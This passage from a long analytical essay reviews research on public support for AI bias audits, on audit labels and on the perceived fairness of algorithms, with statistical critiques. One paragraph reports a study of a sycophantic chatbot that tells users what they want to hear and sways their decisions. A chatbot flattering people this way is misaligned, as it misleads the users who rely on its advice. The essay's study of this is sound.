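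Age predicted support for audits nearly as well. A 70-year-old was about 0.4 points less supportive than an otherwise similar 30-year-old. Kieslich and Lünich suggest that older people have become disillusioned with audits in other areas, though they have no data on this. People who said others often treat them with less respect, don't take them seriously, or threaten them were no more supportive of audits than anyone else. This is in line with the small gap between Black and white Americans in the polls on bias testing.

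### Why perceived discrimination matters more for bans

Kieslich and Lünich think that people who expect serious discrimination want the technology stopped, so a milder rule doesn't satisfy them. The result for bans fits this well. But the coefficient for audits is positive too, so these people weren't rejecting audits in favour of a ban. Participants rated each rule separately and could support a ban while also wanting audits in case a ban was never introduced.

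The results on trust suggest that audits are also less divisive. People who trust the police may welcome a test because they expect the system to pass, and people who don't may welcome it because they expect the system to fail. The Leadership Conference's American poll is consistent with this, since people who expected AI to help them supported bias testing at least as much as people who expected harm.

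The paper doesn't report average support for any of the three rules, so the finding that trust has no effect on support for audits doesn't show that audits are a consensus policy in Germany. Trust would also have no effect if trusting and distrusting people were equally lukewarm about audits.

The coefficient may also be small because nearly everyone gave audits a 4 or a 5, which can't be checked without the averages. In that case, people who saw a lot of discrimination had little room to rate audits higher than others did, however strongly they felt.

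The published coefficients give some indirect evidence on this. They imply a standard deviation of about 1.6 for the answers about audits, which is possible on a scale from 1 to 5 only if the average is no higher than roughly 4.2. Average support therefore seems to have been somewhat below the maximum.

However, the same calculation for the register gives a standard deviation of about 2.05, which is impossible. The maximum on a scale from 1 to 5 is 2, when half the people choose 1 and the other half choose 5. The analysis most likely treated "don't know" answers, which the researchers had coded as −1, as ratings. If this happened with audits too, a standard deviation of 1.6 is compatible with overwhelming support. For example, 92% of people could have chosen 5 while 8% said they didn't know.

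Such an error would affect the coefficients as well as the ceiling. It would count people without an opinion as stronger opponents than people who chose 1, which would distort the coefficients in ways that are hard to predict. It might explain why women appeared half a point less supportive of the register than men, if more women answered "don't know".

The wording of the audit question could also have weakened the link. The question is about testing the system's "dangers", and its example of a tester is a car inspection company. A person who fears that the police will mostly point the cameras at minority neighbourhoods has little reason to think that a technical inspection would prevent that. A question about audits for discrimination might well have shown a stronger link.

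The rule would also bind police forces, which use face recognition, rather than the companies that develop it. Attitudes to the police are unlikely to work in quite the same way as attitudes to AI companies, so the survey is only indirect evidence about mandates for those companies. Repeating the study with a hiring tool and its developer would be useful.

My reading of "discrimination matters for whether to use AI at all" gets some support from a later German survey.

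In *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026) had 488 people read a story in which a tenant and a landlord get legal advice from AI, and an AI tool then mediates their dispute in place of a judge. People who thought AI was fair were more likely to say that the benefits outweighed the risks, with standardised coefficients of 0.232 for advice and 0.263 for mediation. Experience of discrimination again made no significant difference. The fairness scale included a statement that AI's recommendations are trustworthy, so part of the link may reflect trust. The survey had no question on support for audits.

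Other recent surveys relate support for regulation to perceived risk or trust, which are broader than bias. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds more support for regulation among people who see AI as risky, and *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) examines whether perceived risk and trust predict support for slowing AI down or banning some advanced forms of it. But people may see AI as risky because of job losses or false information, without thinking it treats anyone unfairly. Of these surveys, only the one on face recognition relates perceived discrimination to support for audits among the same respondents.

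### Why the link may not be causal

Kieslich and Lünich write about the "effects" of perceived discrimination, but they measured it in the same questionnaire as support for the rules. Their model fits the data well, meaning it reproduces the correlations between the answers. A model in which opposition to face recognition makes people see it as discriminatory could fit equally well. That direction is quite plausible for the ban, because someone who hates the idea of cameras tracking them may agree with any criticism of the technology, including that it discriminates.

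Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements, could also produce some of the link. All five statements about discrimination are critical of face recognition, and all three rules would restrict it, so a person with this tendency will score high on both. The coefficient for audits is small enough that acquiescence could account for a good part of it. Acquiescence would have the opposite effect on the results for trust, where agreeing with the statements means trusting AI or the police, so it could hide a modest tendency for distrustful people to want audits more.

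Political leaning is another possible cause of both attitudes, and the model doesn't adjust for it. In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) analysed a June 2023 telephone survey of 1,506 randomly sampled people in Germany and found that support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on political leaning and on whether people thought the European Union's planned rules were adequate. If left-leaning Germans both see more discrimination in policing and prefer stricter rules in general, the two attitudes will be correlated even if neither causes the other.

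The model also leaves out trust in the companies that make AI. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report in *Americans and AI 2026* that about six in ten US adults lack confidence that companies will develop and use AI responsibly. Since opinion is divided, distrust could easily explain why some people both call AI unfair and want it audited.

Self-interest could have the same effect. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes an American study in which people rated an algorithm as fairer when its prediction favoured them, even if they had read that it was biased against particular groups. People who expect to benefit from AI may therefore see it as fair and also see less need for rules.

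In the German survey, participants were given different descriptions of police face recognition. This experiment couldn't test whether making the technology seem more discriminatory raises support for audits, because the descriptions barely changed perceived discrimination. Whether the police used the technology in real time or afterwards changed it by about 0.03 points, and the purpose changed it by about 0.04. Neither effect was significant.

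## What happens when people are shown evidence of bias

People who see evidence that an AI system is biased come to think AI is less fair, at least for a few minutes. It is still unknown whether they also become more supportive of audits. The most relevant study found strong support for audits among people who had just seen biased images, but the researchers didn't ask anyone else about audits. Experiments with control groups mostly measured outcomes other than support for audits, and usually found small effects on policy views.

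### The GLEaN study

In *GLEaN*, Ding, Bent and Wendell (2026) audited the output of Stable Diffusion XL, a model that makes images from written descriptions. They generated more than a thousand images for each of 40 short prompts, such as "a doctor" and "a felon". They threw out images without a usable front-facing face, lined up the remaining faces by the eyes, and took the median colour at every pixel. This produced one blended portrait per prompt, showing, for example, the model's typical doctor or felon.

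Software classified 91% of the doctors in the images as men and 95% of the nurses as women. On a ten-point scale where higher numbers mean darker skin, doctors averaged 5.3 and convicts 8.7.

To find out whether ordinary people could read this evidence, Ding and colleagues recruited 291 US adults through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take surveys. The sample resembled the US population in age, gender, race and party. They randomly assigned 150 people to see the portraits and 141 to see a table giving the share of men and women and the average skin tone for each prompt. Participants rated five statements about AI at the start and five similar ones at the end, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

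| Statement at the start | Statement at the end | Average at start | Average at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI treats all groups equally | AI represents all groups equally | 3.39 | 2.64 |
| I trust AI's outputs | AI's outputs are trustworthy | 3.64 | 3.13 |
| AI will be good for society | I am optimistic about AI's role in society | 3.48 | 3.30 |
| AI companies develop their technology responsibly | AI companies take adequate steps in developing products | 3.25 | 3.14 |
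| I feel informed about how AI works | I understand how AI works | 3.72 | 3.75 |

The first three changes are statistically significant and the last two are not. The fall in perceived equality is the largest, at about 0.6 standard deviations of the individual changes. Before seeing the evidence, people leaned towards thinking that AI treats groups equally, and afterwards they leaned the other way. The portraits and the table had similar effects, although people spent less time on the portraits (56 seconds, compared with 83 on the table).

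After seeing the evidence and before rating the final five statements, participants rated eight others. One was that they would support "policies requiring AI companies to audit their outputs". It had the highest average rating of the eight, at 4.12 (4.16 in the portrait group and 4.07 in the table group). An average of 4.12 means that at least 56% of those with an opinion agreed, since that is the share needed if every supporter chose 5 and everyone else chose the neutral 3.

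### Why the audit answers don't show an effect

Ding and colleagues showed every participant the evidence and didn't ask about audits beforehand, so there is nothing to compare the 4.12 with. They set out to compare two formats, so this isn't a flaw in their study, and they don't claim that the evidence raised support.

One can make a rough guess at the missing number from YouGov's March 2024 poll, in which 45% strongly supported mandatory bias audits, 28% somewhat supported them, 12% opposed them and 15% weren't sure. Suppose the opponents divide evenly between "somewhat" and "strongly", and leave out the people who weren't sure, as Ding and colleagues did. On the five-point scale, the average is then:

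$$\frac{45 \times 5 + 28 \times 4 + 12 \times 1.5}{85} \approx 4.18$$

YouGov's respondents hadn't looked at any portraits, but their average support was about the same. Counting unsure respondents as neutral instead gives an average of 4.0. The two surveys were two years apart and used different questions and samples, so this comparison can't rule out a modest effect of the evidence. But 4.12 looks like an ordinary level of support for audits.

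Comparing the portraits with the table also can't show whether seeing the bias raised support, because both groups saw the same bias. The difference between the groups would be zero whether each format raised support by a full point or neither had any effect.

The study could in any case detect only a fairly large difference between the formats. Ding and colleagues used a strict significance threshold of 0.01, which a difference passes if it is at least 2.576 times its standard error. For a real difference to pass 80% of the time, it has to be another 0.842 standard errors larger. With groups of 150 and 141, the smallest difference that the study could reliably find, in standard deviations, is:

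$$(2.576 + 0.842) \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{150} + \frac{1}{141}} \approx 0.40$$

Judging from the published figures, answers to the audit question had a standard deviation of about 1.2, so this is about half a point on the scale. If portraits raised support by 0.3 points more than the table did, the study would probably not have detected the difference.

The survey's format also encouraged agreement, because people had to agree or disagree with a statement that mentioned no cost. Some of the support may therefore be acquiescence, but not all of it, since the same people averaged only 3.15 on whether the evidence had changed how they use or think about AI image tools. The order of the questions may matter more. Just before the audit question, participants had considered whether the patterns were "a serious concern" and could cause real-world harm, which would incline most people to support a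 remedy.

Even the fall in perceived fairness is hard to interpret, because the first statement was about whether AI *treats* groups equally and the last was about whether it *represents* them equally. Someone who has just seen a page of male bankers and female nurses could reject the last statement while still believing that AI would treat them fairly if they applied for a loan. Ding and colleagues changed the wording to avoid exact repetition, but without a control group they cannot show how much of the 0.74-point fall comes from the new wording. Wording is unlikely to explain all of it, because the fall is large and similar to the fall in trust.

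### The result for Republicans

Republicans who saw the portraits were more likely to call the patterns a serious concern than those who saw the table (3.90 versus 3.02). Democrats were very concerned and independents fairly neutral in both groups. Ding and colleagues suggest that portraits may reach people who otherwise respond least to information about bias.

This is one of only two significant results from 114 tests of whether the formats worked differently by gender, race or party. The other is that men, unlike women, saw white-collar workers as lighter-skinned in the portraits than in the table. With a threshold of 0.01, chance alone would produce about one false positive on average. If the tests were independent, it would produce two or more about a third of the time.

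The Republican result is stronger than the threshold requires, with a p-value below 0.001. Still, 114 independent tests would produce at least one result that strong by chance about 11% of the time, and this one is based on 85 Republicans. It deserves another study before campaigners rely on it. If it is real, it could mean that the portraits worried Republicans or that the table reassured them, and a study would need a control group to tell which. The result is also about concern, and the effect of format on support for audits did not differ significantly by party.

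### Experiments with control groups

There is good evidence that people judge an algorithm more harshly when they learn that it discriminates. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,193 people in total. Participants read about an algorithm that helps companies decide whom to interview, or one that helps courts decide whom to release on bail. Some then read that the algorithm favoured historically privileged groups over similar people from other groups, and others read that it treated everyone alike. A control group read neither. People condemned the discriminatory algorithm and approved of the one that treated everyone alike, whatever their politics, race or gender.

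However, Lima and colleagues told people outright that the algorithm discriminated. Real audit results, such as those for pymetrics, are seldom that clear. The experiments also measured opinions of the algorithm, not of rules governing it.

The FrameWorks Institute, a think tank that helps campaigners choose their messages, asked about audits in its research for *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026). It surveyed 7,867 US adults in three rounds between July 2022 and March 2023. Most participants read a short message about AI for at least 30 seconds, and a control group went straight to the questions. One message explained that AI trained on biased data repeats the bias. Others compared AI to an echo or an amplifier of society's biases, or appealed to fairness, rights or justice.

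Participants then rated policies that included a legal requirement for companies to publish two independent audits of their training data. From the second round, the policies also included a yearly evaluation of AI products for bias. Unlike most polls, the instructions warned that some of the policies might raise taxes.

These experiments therefore had nearly everything the GLEaN study lacked, but FrameWorks Institute published their effects on beliefs about AI and not on support for policies. The amplifier message reduced agreement that AI is unbiased by 4% relative to the control group and raised agreement that biased AI causes harm by 3.6%, though the second effect was only marginally significant. The echo message raised agreement that biased generative AI causes harm by 6.5% when it included the claim that AI serves the powerful, but had no significant effect without that claim.

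The researchers may have missed a change in support for policies. FrameWorks looks for messages that campaigners can use, so it had every reason to publish a clear increase, and it didn't report one. But the researchers tested so many messages that each group had only about 225 people, if the groups were equal. By the same calculation as before, with the more usual threshold of 0.05, they could reliably detect only effects of about a quarter of a standard deviation or more. They also averaged answers about audits, personal data, lawsuits and other policies into a single score, so an increase in support for audits alone might barely have changed it.

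Evidence of bias may have only a weak effect on support for audits, because people who accept that AI is biased may blame someone other than the company. In interviews, FrameWorks Institute found that many people regard AI as an objective tool and blame any harm on whoever misuses it. Participants in the GLEaN study strongly agreed (4.11) that the patterns they saw reflected broader issues in society. If society or a few bad users are to blame, an audit of the company isn't the obvious remedy. When FrameWorks's interviewees discussed solutions after reading the amplifier message, they brought up government regulation, better training for programmers, media literacy and warning notices, but the published list doesn't include audits.

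Other experiments measured support for regulation more directly, but gave people information about jobs rather than bias. Heinrich and Witko (2025), in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, gave people news about how technology would affect either routine or white-collar work, and compared them with a placebo group. On average, the news had only a modest effect on support for regulation, although the researchers had expected it to raise support, especially among people whose own kind of job was at risk. People who knew more about technology responded strongly, perhaps because they could more easily see how the news affected them. If evidence of bias works the same way, it may have little effect on support among the majority who have no firm views about AI.

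In message tests with 1,063 people, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and existential risk, the possibility that AI destroys humanity, had the least. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments in which 10,800 people read headlines about catastrophe, about present-day effects of AI or about its benefits. People worried much more about immediate harms such as bias than about extinction, and headlines about catastrophe didn't distract them from those harms. Concern about a harm doesn't necessarily mean support for a particular rule, though.

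### Being hired by an algorithm

In February 2023, researchers ran a field experiment on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to test whether personal experience changes minds more than a table or headline does. They first surveyed American workers on whether algorithms should replace people in government decisions such as where to send police patrols, who gets food stamps and who gets parole. They then offered the workers a choice of two tasks, one paying $1 and the other $3.

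Nearly everyone would want the second task. An algorithm or a named member of staff then supposedly judged whether each worker was good enough for it, but both the verdict and the apparent judge were assigned at random. Four to seven days after the task, an apparently unrelated employer asked the workers the government questions again, and 1,502 completed this final survey.

Having an algorithm for a boss made no difference to these views, even among workers it had turned down for the better-paid task. Workers did notice the treatment, since those with an algorithmic boss were less satisfied and put in less effort, and many of those it turned down complained. One wrote, "Algorithms have bugs sometimes." They evidently didn't connect being turned down with how a government should allocate food stamps.

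What the workers read did affect their support for algorithms. Each worker was randomly assigned eight short expert comments to rate, which were mostly favourable to AI, mostly critical of it, or about fashion. One critical comment explained that an AI system can discriminate by race without using race, by relying on things that go with it, such as living in a poor neighbourhood. Support for letting algorithms decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building was 12 percentage points higher after favourable comments and 8 points lower after critical ones, compared with no information about AI. The comments had only small effects on support for algorithms in decisions about punishing individuals, such as parole, where support was already lowest.

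These effects were still present several days later, in a survey that gave people no reason to please the researchers. Even workers who liked the idea of algorithms in government became less keen after reading criticism, and even sceptics became keener after reading praise. Criticism had little effect on people who were already sceptical, which suggests that it may do little to raise support for audits above the existing three-quarters.

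The outcome was support for *using* algorithms, which is closer to the question of a ban than of an audit. In the German survey on police face recognition, perceived discrimination was more than three times as strongly associated with support for a ban as with support for testing. If that pattern holds here, the same critical comments would have changed views on audits by less than 8 points. The comments also covered several faults besides discrimination, although about a quarter of those who read the critical set named racial discrimination and unfairness as the most persuasive point. Only 15% of the workers were familiar with ChatGPT at the time. People have heard much more about AI since then, so their opinions may be harder to change.

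### Auditing a system oneself

Taking part in an audit is a more intensive way of seeing evidence of bias. In *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 45 students at a US university spent 40 minutes looking for harmful outputs from an earlier version of Stable Diffusion, after a short introduction with examples from experts. They used a website that shows the results of two prompts side by side, and could then write reports and discuss them with one another.

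People seem to have noticed bias largely by comparing pictures from different prompts. One student from Pakistan thought the pictures for "Pakistani people" looked fine until seeing the better-quality pictures for "Indian people". About three-quarters of the 164 reports compared prompts in this way. Bias is often invisible in a single output, so someone who uses an image model every day may be less aware of it than someone who has spent a minute on the GLEaN table.

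Four months later, Deng and colleagues contacted the 37 students who had agreed to further questions. Of the 17 who replied, 15 said that the session had changed their awareness of how AI can cause harm or perpetuate bias, and about half said they had since looked for such problems in daily life. Four months would be a long time for the effect of a single session to last, but the students who replied were probably the more interested ones, and the 15 make up only a third of those who took part. The question also asked directly about a change in awareness, so some students may have said yes out of politeness. Without a control group, the study cannot show how much they would have learned about AI bias anyway over four months at university.

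Deng and colleagues didn't ask about policy. Doing an audit could plausibly make people want more of them, because they have seen that audits find problems. It could also make people doubt that a company's own audit would find much, if a few students can find problems in under an hour.

### An experiment that would answer the question

The GLEaN portraits would be good material for a better test, because the evidence in that study changed people's views of bias much more than their views of companies. Perceived equality fell by 0.74 points, while belief that companies develop AI responsibly fell by 0.11.

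A good experiment would show the portraits to one group, harmless AI images such as landscapes to a second, and evidence of a different AI fault, such as factual errors, to a third. If support for audits rose as much in the third group as in the first, the cause would be bad news about AI in general rather than bias in particular.

All three groups would answer the audit question before any question about harm or concern. They would choose between compulsory outside audits, voluntary audits and no audits, with a stated cost for compulsory audits. A week or more later, they would answer the same question in a survey that appeared unrelated, as in the Mechanical Turk experiment.

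The experiment would need to be large. In the German survey, one point more perceived discrimination went with 0.162 points more support for audits. If that link were entirely causal and held for Americans looking at AI images, a 0.74-point change in perceived fairness would raise support by about 0.12 points, or a tenth of a standard deviation. To detect an effect of that size 80% of the time at the 0.05 threshold, each group would need:

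$$n = \frac{2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2}{0.1^2} \approx 1{,}570$$

The GLEaN study had fewer than 300 participants, so it would probably have missed an effect of this size even with a control group. Three groups of 1,570 would require about 4,700 people. At $1 per participant, the rate Ding and colleagues paid, two surveys would cost less than $10,000 before the platform's fees.

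## Whether an audit makes people see a system as fairer

People who hear that an AI system has passed an audit usually say they trust it more. It is much less clear whether they also think it is fairer, because experiments on audit labels have mostly measured trust. Experiments on perceived fairness suggest that people consider a system somewhat less fair when they see evidence of bias, but care more about whether it decided in their favour.

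### Labels and trust

Few people will ever read an audit report, so in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) tested a label like the ones on organic food. A Swiss foundation developed the label, called the Digital Trust Label, for digital services that pass an outside audit. It covers security, data protection, reliability and "fair user interaction", which includes treating all users equally.

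The survey covered 302 people in Switzerland, a sample that matched the population in age and gender. Each person picked one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loans) and one low-stakes use (music, route planning or price comparison), and rated their trust in each from 0 to 100. Participants then learned about the label and rated the same two systems again as if both had earned it. Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for the high-stakes systems and from 67 to 73 for the low-stakes ones. On average, people still trusted high-stakes systems with the label less than low-stakes systems without it.

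The study had no control group, and the questions probably encouraged people to raise their ratings. Between the two ratings, Scharowski and colleagues asked people whether a label would make them more likely to accept an AI's decision. The 71% who said yes then had an obvious reason to give a higher second rating.

Scharowski and colleagues describe the effect in high-stakes cases as medium-sized, at about 0.5 standard deviations. But this figure divides the rise in trust by the spread of individual *changes*. Dividing by the spread of the original ratings, which is closer to how most experiments report effects, gives a smaller number:

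$$\frac{9.12}{17.92} \approx 0.51 \qquad \text{but} \qquad \frac{9.12}{30.76} \approx 0.30$$

de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, avoided the first problem by showing the label to some people and not to others. Their first two experiments had 128 and 232 participants, recruited through social media and direct messages. In the second, a label listing seven requirements for trustworthy AI raised trust in the competence of MyJob, a fictional program that screens job applicants, by 2.6 points on a seven-point scale. The third experiment had 846 participants who resembled the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity. There, the same label on the same program raised trust by only 0.8 points, which is the more believable figure.

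Even the 0.8 may overstate the effect for real products. Participants who didn't see a label on MyJob read that some AI systems have a certificate and that this one had not received one. Companies rarely advertise that they lack a certificate, so the gap may partly reflect a penalty for the unlabelled program. The same experiment provides some evidence of such a penalty, since people who could compare an unlabelled system with a labelled one rated the unlabelled one 0.3 points lower on competence than people who saw no labels at all.

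The label also added 0.9 points to a second measure of trust, which included statements such as "MyJob cares about my well-being." No audit could show that a screening program cares about anyone, so part of the effect seems to come from a general good impression unrelated to what the auditors checked.

Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust?*, found that seals generally did not affect trust in an AI system, although trust rose among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. This may explain why de Almeida and colleagues found a clear effect. Their text described a specialist foundation, a panel of experts and criteria from a European Commission group, all of which sound reputable.

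Labels may also have less effect once people have used a system. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), participants discussed a real personal dilemma with a sycophantic chatbot, which tends to tell users what they want to hear. Labels warning about this lowered trust by only 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, had little effect on how far the chatbot's advice swayed people, and didn't make them feel any less understood. The study tested warnings rather than certificates, but people who have just had a pleasant conversation with a chatbot may not pay much attention to either.

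### Does more trust mean more perceived fairness?

The direct evidence on certificates and fairness comes from interviews that Scharowski and colleagues held with 12 people before their survey. Some thought the label would make AI fairer, or at least set a general standard. But only two of the 12 indicated that "fair user interaction" matched what they had expected it to cover, compared with 11 for security. One interviewee asked, "what is fair?" and complained that such terms are too subjective to measure. A label that certifies fairness may therefore reassure people about something the auditors never examined.

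Experiments on claims about fairness are more informative, though they don't mention audits. In the two experiments by Lima and colleagues, participants who read that the algorithm treated everyone alike rated it fairer than the control group did, for both hiring and bail, and were more supportive of using it.

Participants had only the researchers' assurance, with no test results or auditor to support it. If an assurance alone raises perceived fairness, an experiment on audits needs a group that hears only the company's own assurance, as well as a group that hears nothing. Without the assurance group, researchers can't tell whether the audit adds anything. The label experiments did not include an assurance group.

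The type of assurance matters as well. Morse, Teodorescu and Bart (2024), in *Perceptions of Algorithmic Criteria*, a working paper from the Brookings Institution, asked 575 full-time workers in the United States to imagine applying for a job at a company that screens applicants with AI. Everyone read a notice that the algorithms were "designed to uphold inclusive and fair recruiting practices". For a control group, the notice ended there. Others read one of three additions:

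- The algorithms do not consider characteristics such as race, gender and age.
- They ensure that Black and white applicants have similar chances of getting an interview.
- They ensure that *qualified* Black and white applicants have similar chances of getting an interview.

On a five-point scale of procedural fairness, the blind algorithm averaged 3.57 and the control 3.35. The other two conditions averaged 3.31 and 3.39, so neither was rated noticeably fairer than the control. The blind algorithm's higher average came from women and non-binary participants, since men's ratings hardly varied with the notice.

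But participants barely noticed the other two criteria, so the experiment doesn't show that people dislike them. Morse and colleagues found that people who had read about equal chances were not significantly more likely than the control group to think that the algorithms ensured them. Presumably the notice's general promise of fairness had already given everyone that impression.

The paper also reports that the third addition made the algorithms seem less fair than the control, but the average fairness rating was slightly higher with that addition (3.39) than in the control group (3.35). This discrepancy is probably because the researchers coded the groups to compare each addition with the average of all four groups instead of with the control.

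### What else moves perceived fairness

*Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Wang, Harper and Zhu, 2020) reports an experiment from early 2019 in which participants had a personal stake in the result. The researchers told 579 workers on Mechanical Turk that the site was trying out an algorithm to decide who gets its "Masters" qualification, which opens up better-paid tasks. Each worker saw a table of the algorithm's error rates by gender, age and race. In one version, the rates were all around 6%. In the other, the error rate was 2.6% for men and 10.7% for women, and 0.7% for white workers and at least 5.8% for every other racial group. The workers then entered their ID and saw a pass or fail result, which the researchers had in fact chosen at random.

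Being failed by the algorithm lowered workers' ratings of its fairness by 1.03 points on a seven-point scale, while seeing the biased table lowered them by 0.40. Workers therefore rated a biased algorithm that passed them about 0.6 points fairer than an even-handed one that failed them. This is a problem for anyone who hopes audits will make hiring software seem fair, because most applicants for most jobs are turned down and will often have a strong personal reason to call the software unfair.

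The 0.40 is an average of two very different effects. The published coefficients imply that the biased table lowered fairness ratings by about a full point when workers had read that an outside company built the algorithm, and by almost nothing when an in-house team had built it. Wang and colleagues tested ten such combinations, so a fluke or two might be expected, but chance would not easily produce a result this strong. Employers often buy their screening software, as the 156 employers in the pymetrics data did. For them, bad audit results could do more damage than the average suggests.

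People also judge an algorithm more harshly than a person who makes the same decision. For *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Treyger, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 5,000 Americans read about a well-qualified applicant who didn't get a job after submitting a résumé and a video interview. When AI had assessed the applicant, 65% called the process unfair or somewhat unfair, compared with 23% when human resources staff had done it.

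This gap seems to come more from doubts about whether AI picks the right people than from suspicion of bias. Respondents who read about the AI were 20 percentage points more likely than those who read about human recruiters to say that the process might miss the best candidates, and 9 points more likely to say that it wasn't transparent. They were only about 3 points more likely to suspect bias, which many respondents suspected in both cases. An audit that tests only for bias wouldn't address the complaint that most distinguishes AI from human recruiters, that it might miss the best candidates.

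Perceived fairness also depends on the type of decision. Lima and colleagues cite a 2021 review by Starke and colleagues, which found that it varies a great deal between areas of life. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* describes a review that found it varies with the specific task and its stakes. An audit label that makes a loan system seem fairer may therefore not have the same effect for a parole system.

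The table shows the main effects on a common scale. They come from different samples and years, so only large differences between them mean much. The older effects were also measured before chatbots were widely used.

| What people learned | Outcome | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| AI, not staff, rejected a qualified applicant (Treyger and colleagues) | Perceived fairness | About −1.1 |
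| The algorithm failed them instead of passing them (Wang and colleagues) | Perceived fairness | −0.7 |
| Its error rates were unequal, not equal (Wang and colleagues) | Perceived fairness | −0.3 |
| It ignores race, gender and age (Morse and colleagues) | Perceived fairness | +0.3 |
| It has a certificate, for high-stakes uses (Scharowski and colleagues) | Trust | +0.3 |
| It has a certificate, compared with explicitly having none (de Almeida and colleagues) | Trust in competence | +0.7 |

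The first figure is a rough conversion from percentages that assumes opinions follow a bell curve. Even allowing for that, the penalty for using AI at all appears several times as large as the effect of either kind of information about bias.

### How an audit can give false assurance

A label can raise trust without any change in measured bias. Participants in the label experiments judged descriptions of systems, so there was no measured bias, and they trusted the label because they had no way to check it. This trust is harmless if only good systems earn labels, but the label gives false assurance when a system passes an audit and is still biased or performs poorly.

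This can happen when the audit mostly covers other things. Only six of the 35 criteria behind the Digital Trust Label concern fair user interaction, and the rest are about security, data protection and reliability. Someone who sees the label on hiring software could easily assume that auditors have compared its selection rates for men and women.

The most reassuring safeguard, blindness to race and gender, may not work. Morse and colleagues point out that an algorithm can discriminate without using either one, because other information in an application reveals them. Treyger and colleagues describe how Amazon's abandoned recruiting algorithm was biased against résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's college". Deleting the applicant's gender from the form wouldn't have fixed that. In the experiment, blindness was the only one of the three criteria that clearly made the algorithms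 seem fairer, although Morse and three colleagues had argued in earlier theoretical work that it would be the weakest signal of a fair procedure.

An audit can also produce misleading numbers. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) describes a study by Sariola and colleagues of age discrimination in hiring, in which algorithms looked unbiased on the usual measures. But the test data were biased, and correcting for this revealed a 10-point gap between groups.

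The same paper warns that a tool can seem neutral only because it works badly. A program that picked applicants by coin toss would select men and women at nearly the same rate and easily pass the four-fifths rule. But it would often miss the best candidates, a common fear about AI among RAND's respondents.

Honest audits sometimes find bias, which can make a system seem less fair. In the GLEaN study, people thought AI was less equal after seeing evidence of bias, and workers in Wang and colleagues' study rated the algorithm with unequal error rates as less fair. Bad news about one system may also make other systems seem less fair. Treyger and colleagues' respondents read a second story, about a wrongly refused claim for unemployment benefits. Among respondents told that AI had made this mistake, 74% called the process unfair if the first story had also been about AI, compared with 65% if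 it had been about human recruiters.

According to OwnYourAI, a company that advises businesses on AI, trust falls more sharply when a certified system performs unreliably than when an uncertified one does, because the certificate has raised expectations. This claim comes from a vendor's summary, not a study, so it is only a plausible hypothesis.

A company that wants public trust therefore has a reason to choose a lenient auditor. A strict one is more likely to find problems, and the public may not be able to tell their labels apart.

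### Do published results and named auditors solve this?

One response is that the law should require companies to publish the full audit results and name the auditor. People could then see whether a system passed, and would discount a certificate from an auditor they had no reason to trust.

Both halves of this reply have some support. The workers in Wang and colleagues' experiment responded to the error rates, so ordinary people can use published numbers. If seals affect only those who trust the issuer, as Wischnewski and colleagues found, a seal from an unknown consultancy shouldn't mislead many people.

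But the effect of published results in real life is probably smaller than 0.40 points. The workers had to correctly answer quiz questions about what they had read before they could continue. A job applicant wouldn't have that help and might have to find the table on a company's website and work out what it means.

Openness also brought companies little benefit in that experiment. Some workers read that the organisation published the algorithm's features, how it was optimised and how accurate it was, while others read that it published nothing. Based on the coefficients, openness raised perceived fairness by about 0.1 points when the error rates were equal, which is indistinguishable from zero, and lowered it by about 0.4 points when they were unequal. The difference between these two effects is only just statistically significant. If it is real, companies with equal error rates gain almost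 nothing by being open and those with unequal rates lose, so few would publish voluntarily. This is a decent argument for making publication compulsory, but not for expecting it to increase trust.

Accurate published figures can also mislead. The pooled ratio for pymetrics would have reassured most readers, but it did not show the adverse impact in individual positions.

Naming the auditor has a similar weakness, because people can trust an institution without knowing how thorough its audit was. Critics complained that HireVue misrepresented the results of its audit even though the auditor was named. Not everyone insists on an independent auditor, either. In interviews about AI labels, *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) found mixed preferences between self-certification by companies and certification by third parties.

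Publication is more likely to work through journalists, researchers and lawyers, who have the time to read an audit and a reason to look for problems. They can expose a misleading label even if most applicants never open the report, but only if the report gives enough detail to check the result, such as selection rates for each position.

### What changes when audits are compulsory

The label experiments compare a certified system with an uncertified one. If the law required every company to have an audit, this contrast would disappear, and people could no longer use an audit label to tell one product from another. Labelled systems also seem to gain some of their trust at the expense of unlabelled rivals, and they would lose that advantage if every system had a label. A mandate could still raise trust in AI as a whole, but these experiments can't show whether it would.

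Requiring companies to have an audit is also different from requiring them to pass one. If companies had to publish the results, some would be bad, and people would probably think less of those systems. The audit would have worked, since people should think a biased system is unfair. So audits build trust, at best, in systems that pass, and a rise in public trust is a poor way to judge an audit law. A better measure is whether people trust systems with good results more than systems with bad ones.

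The most important case for policy is an audit that finds bias and leads the company to fix it, but none of these experiments asked people to judge such a system. People might see it as fairer than a system that passed at the first attempt, because the audit was evidently effective, or they might remember only that it had been biased.

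## Whom people want to do the auditing

When pollsters offer Americans a choice of overseers for AI, respondents prefer independent experts to both the government and the companies. The pollsters don't specify who would hire or pay these experts, so it is unclear what would make them independent. When the only choice is between government and companies, people slightly prefer government, though not in every country.

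### Independent experts, the government or the companies

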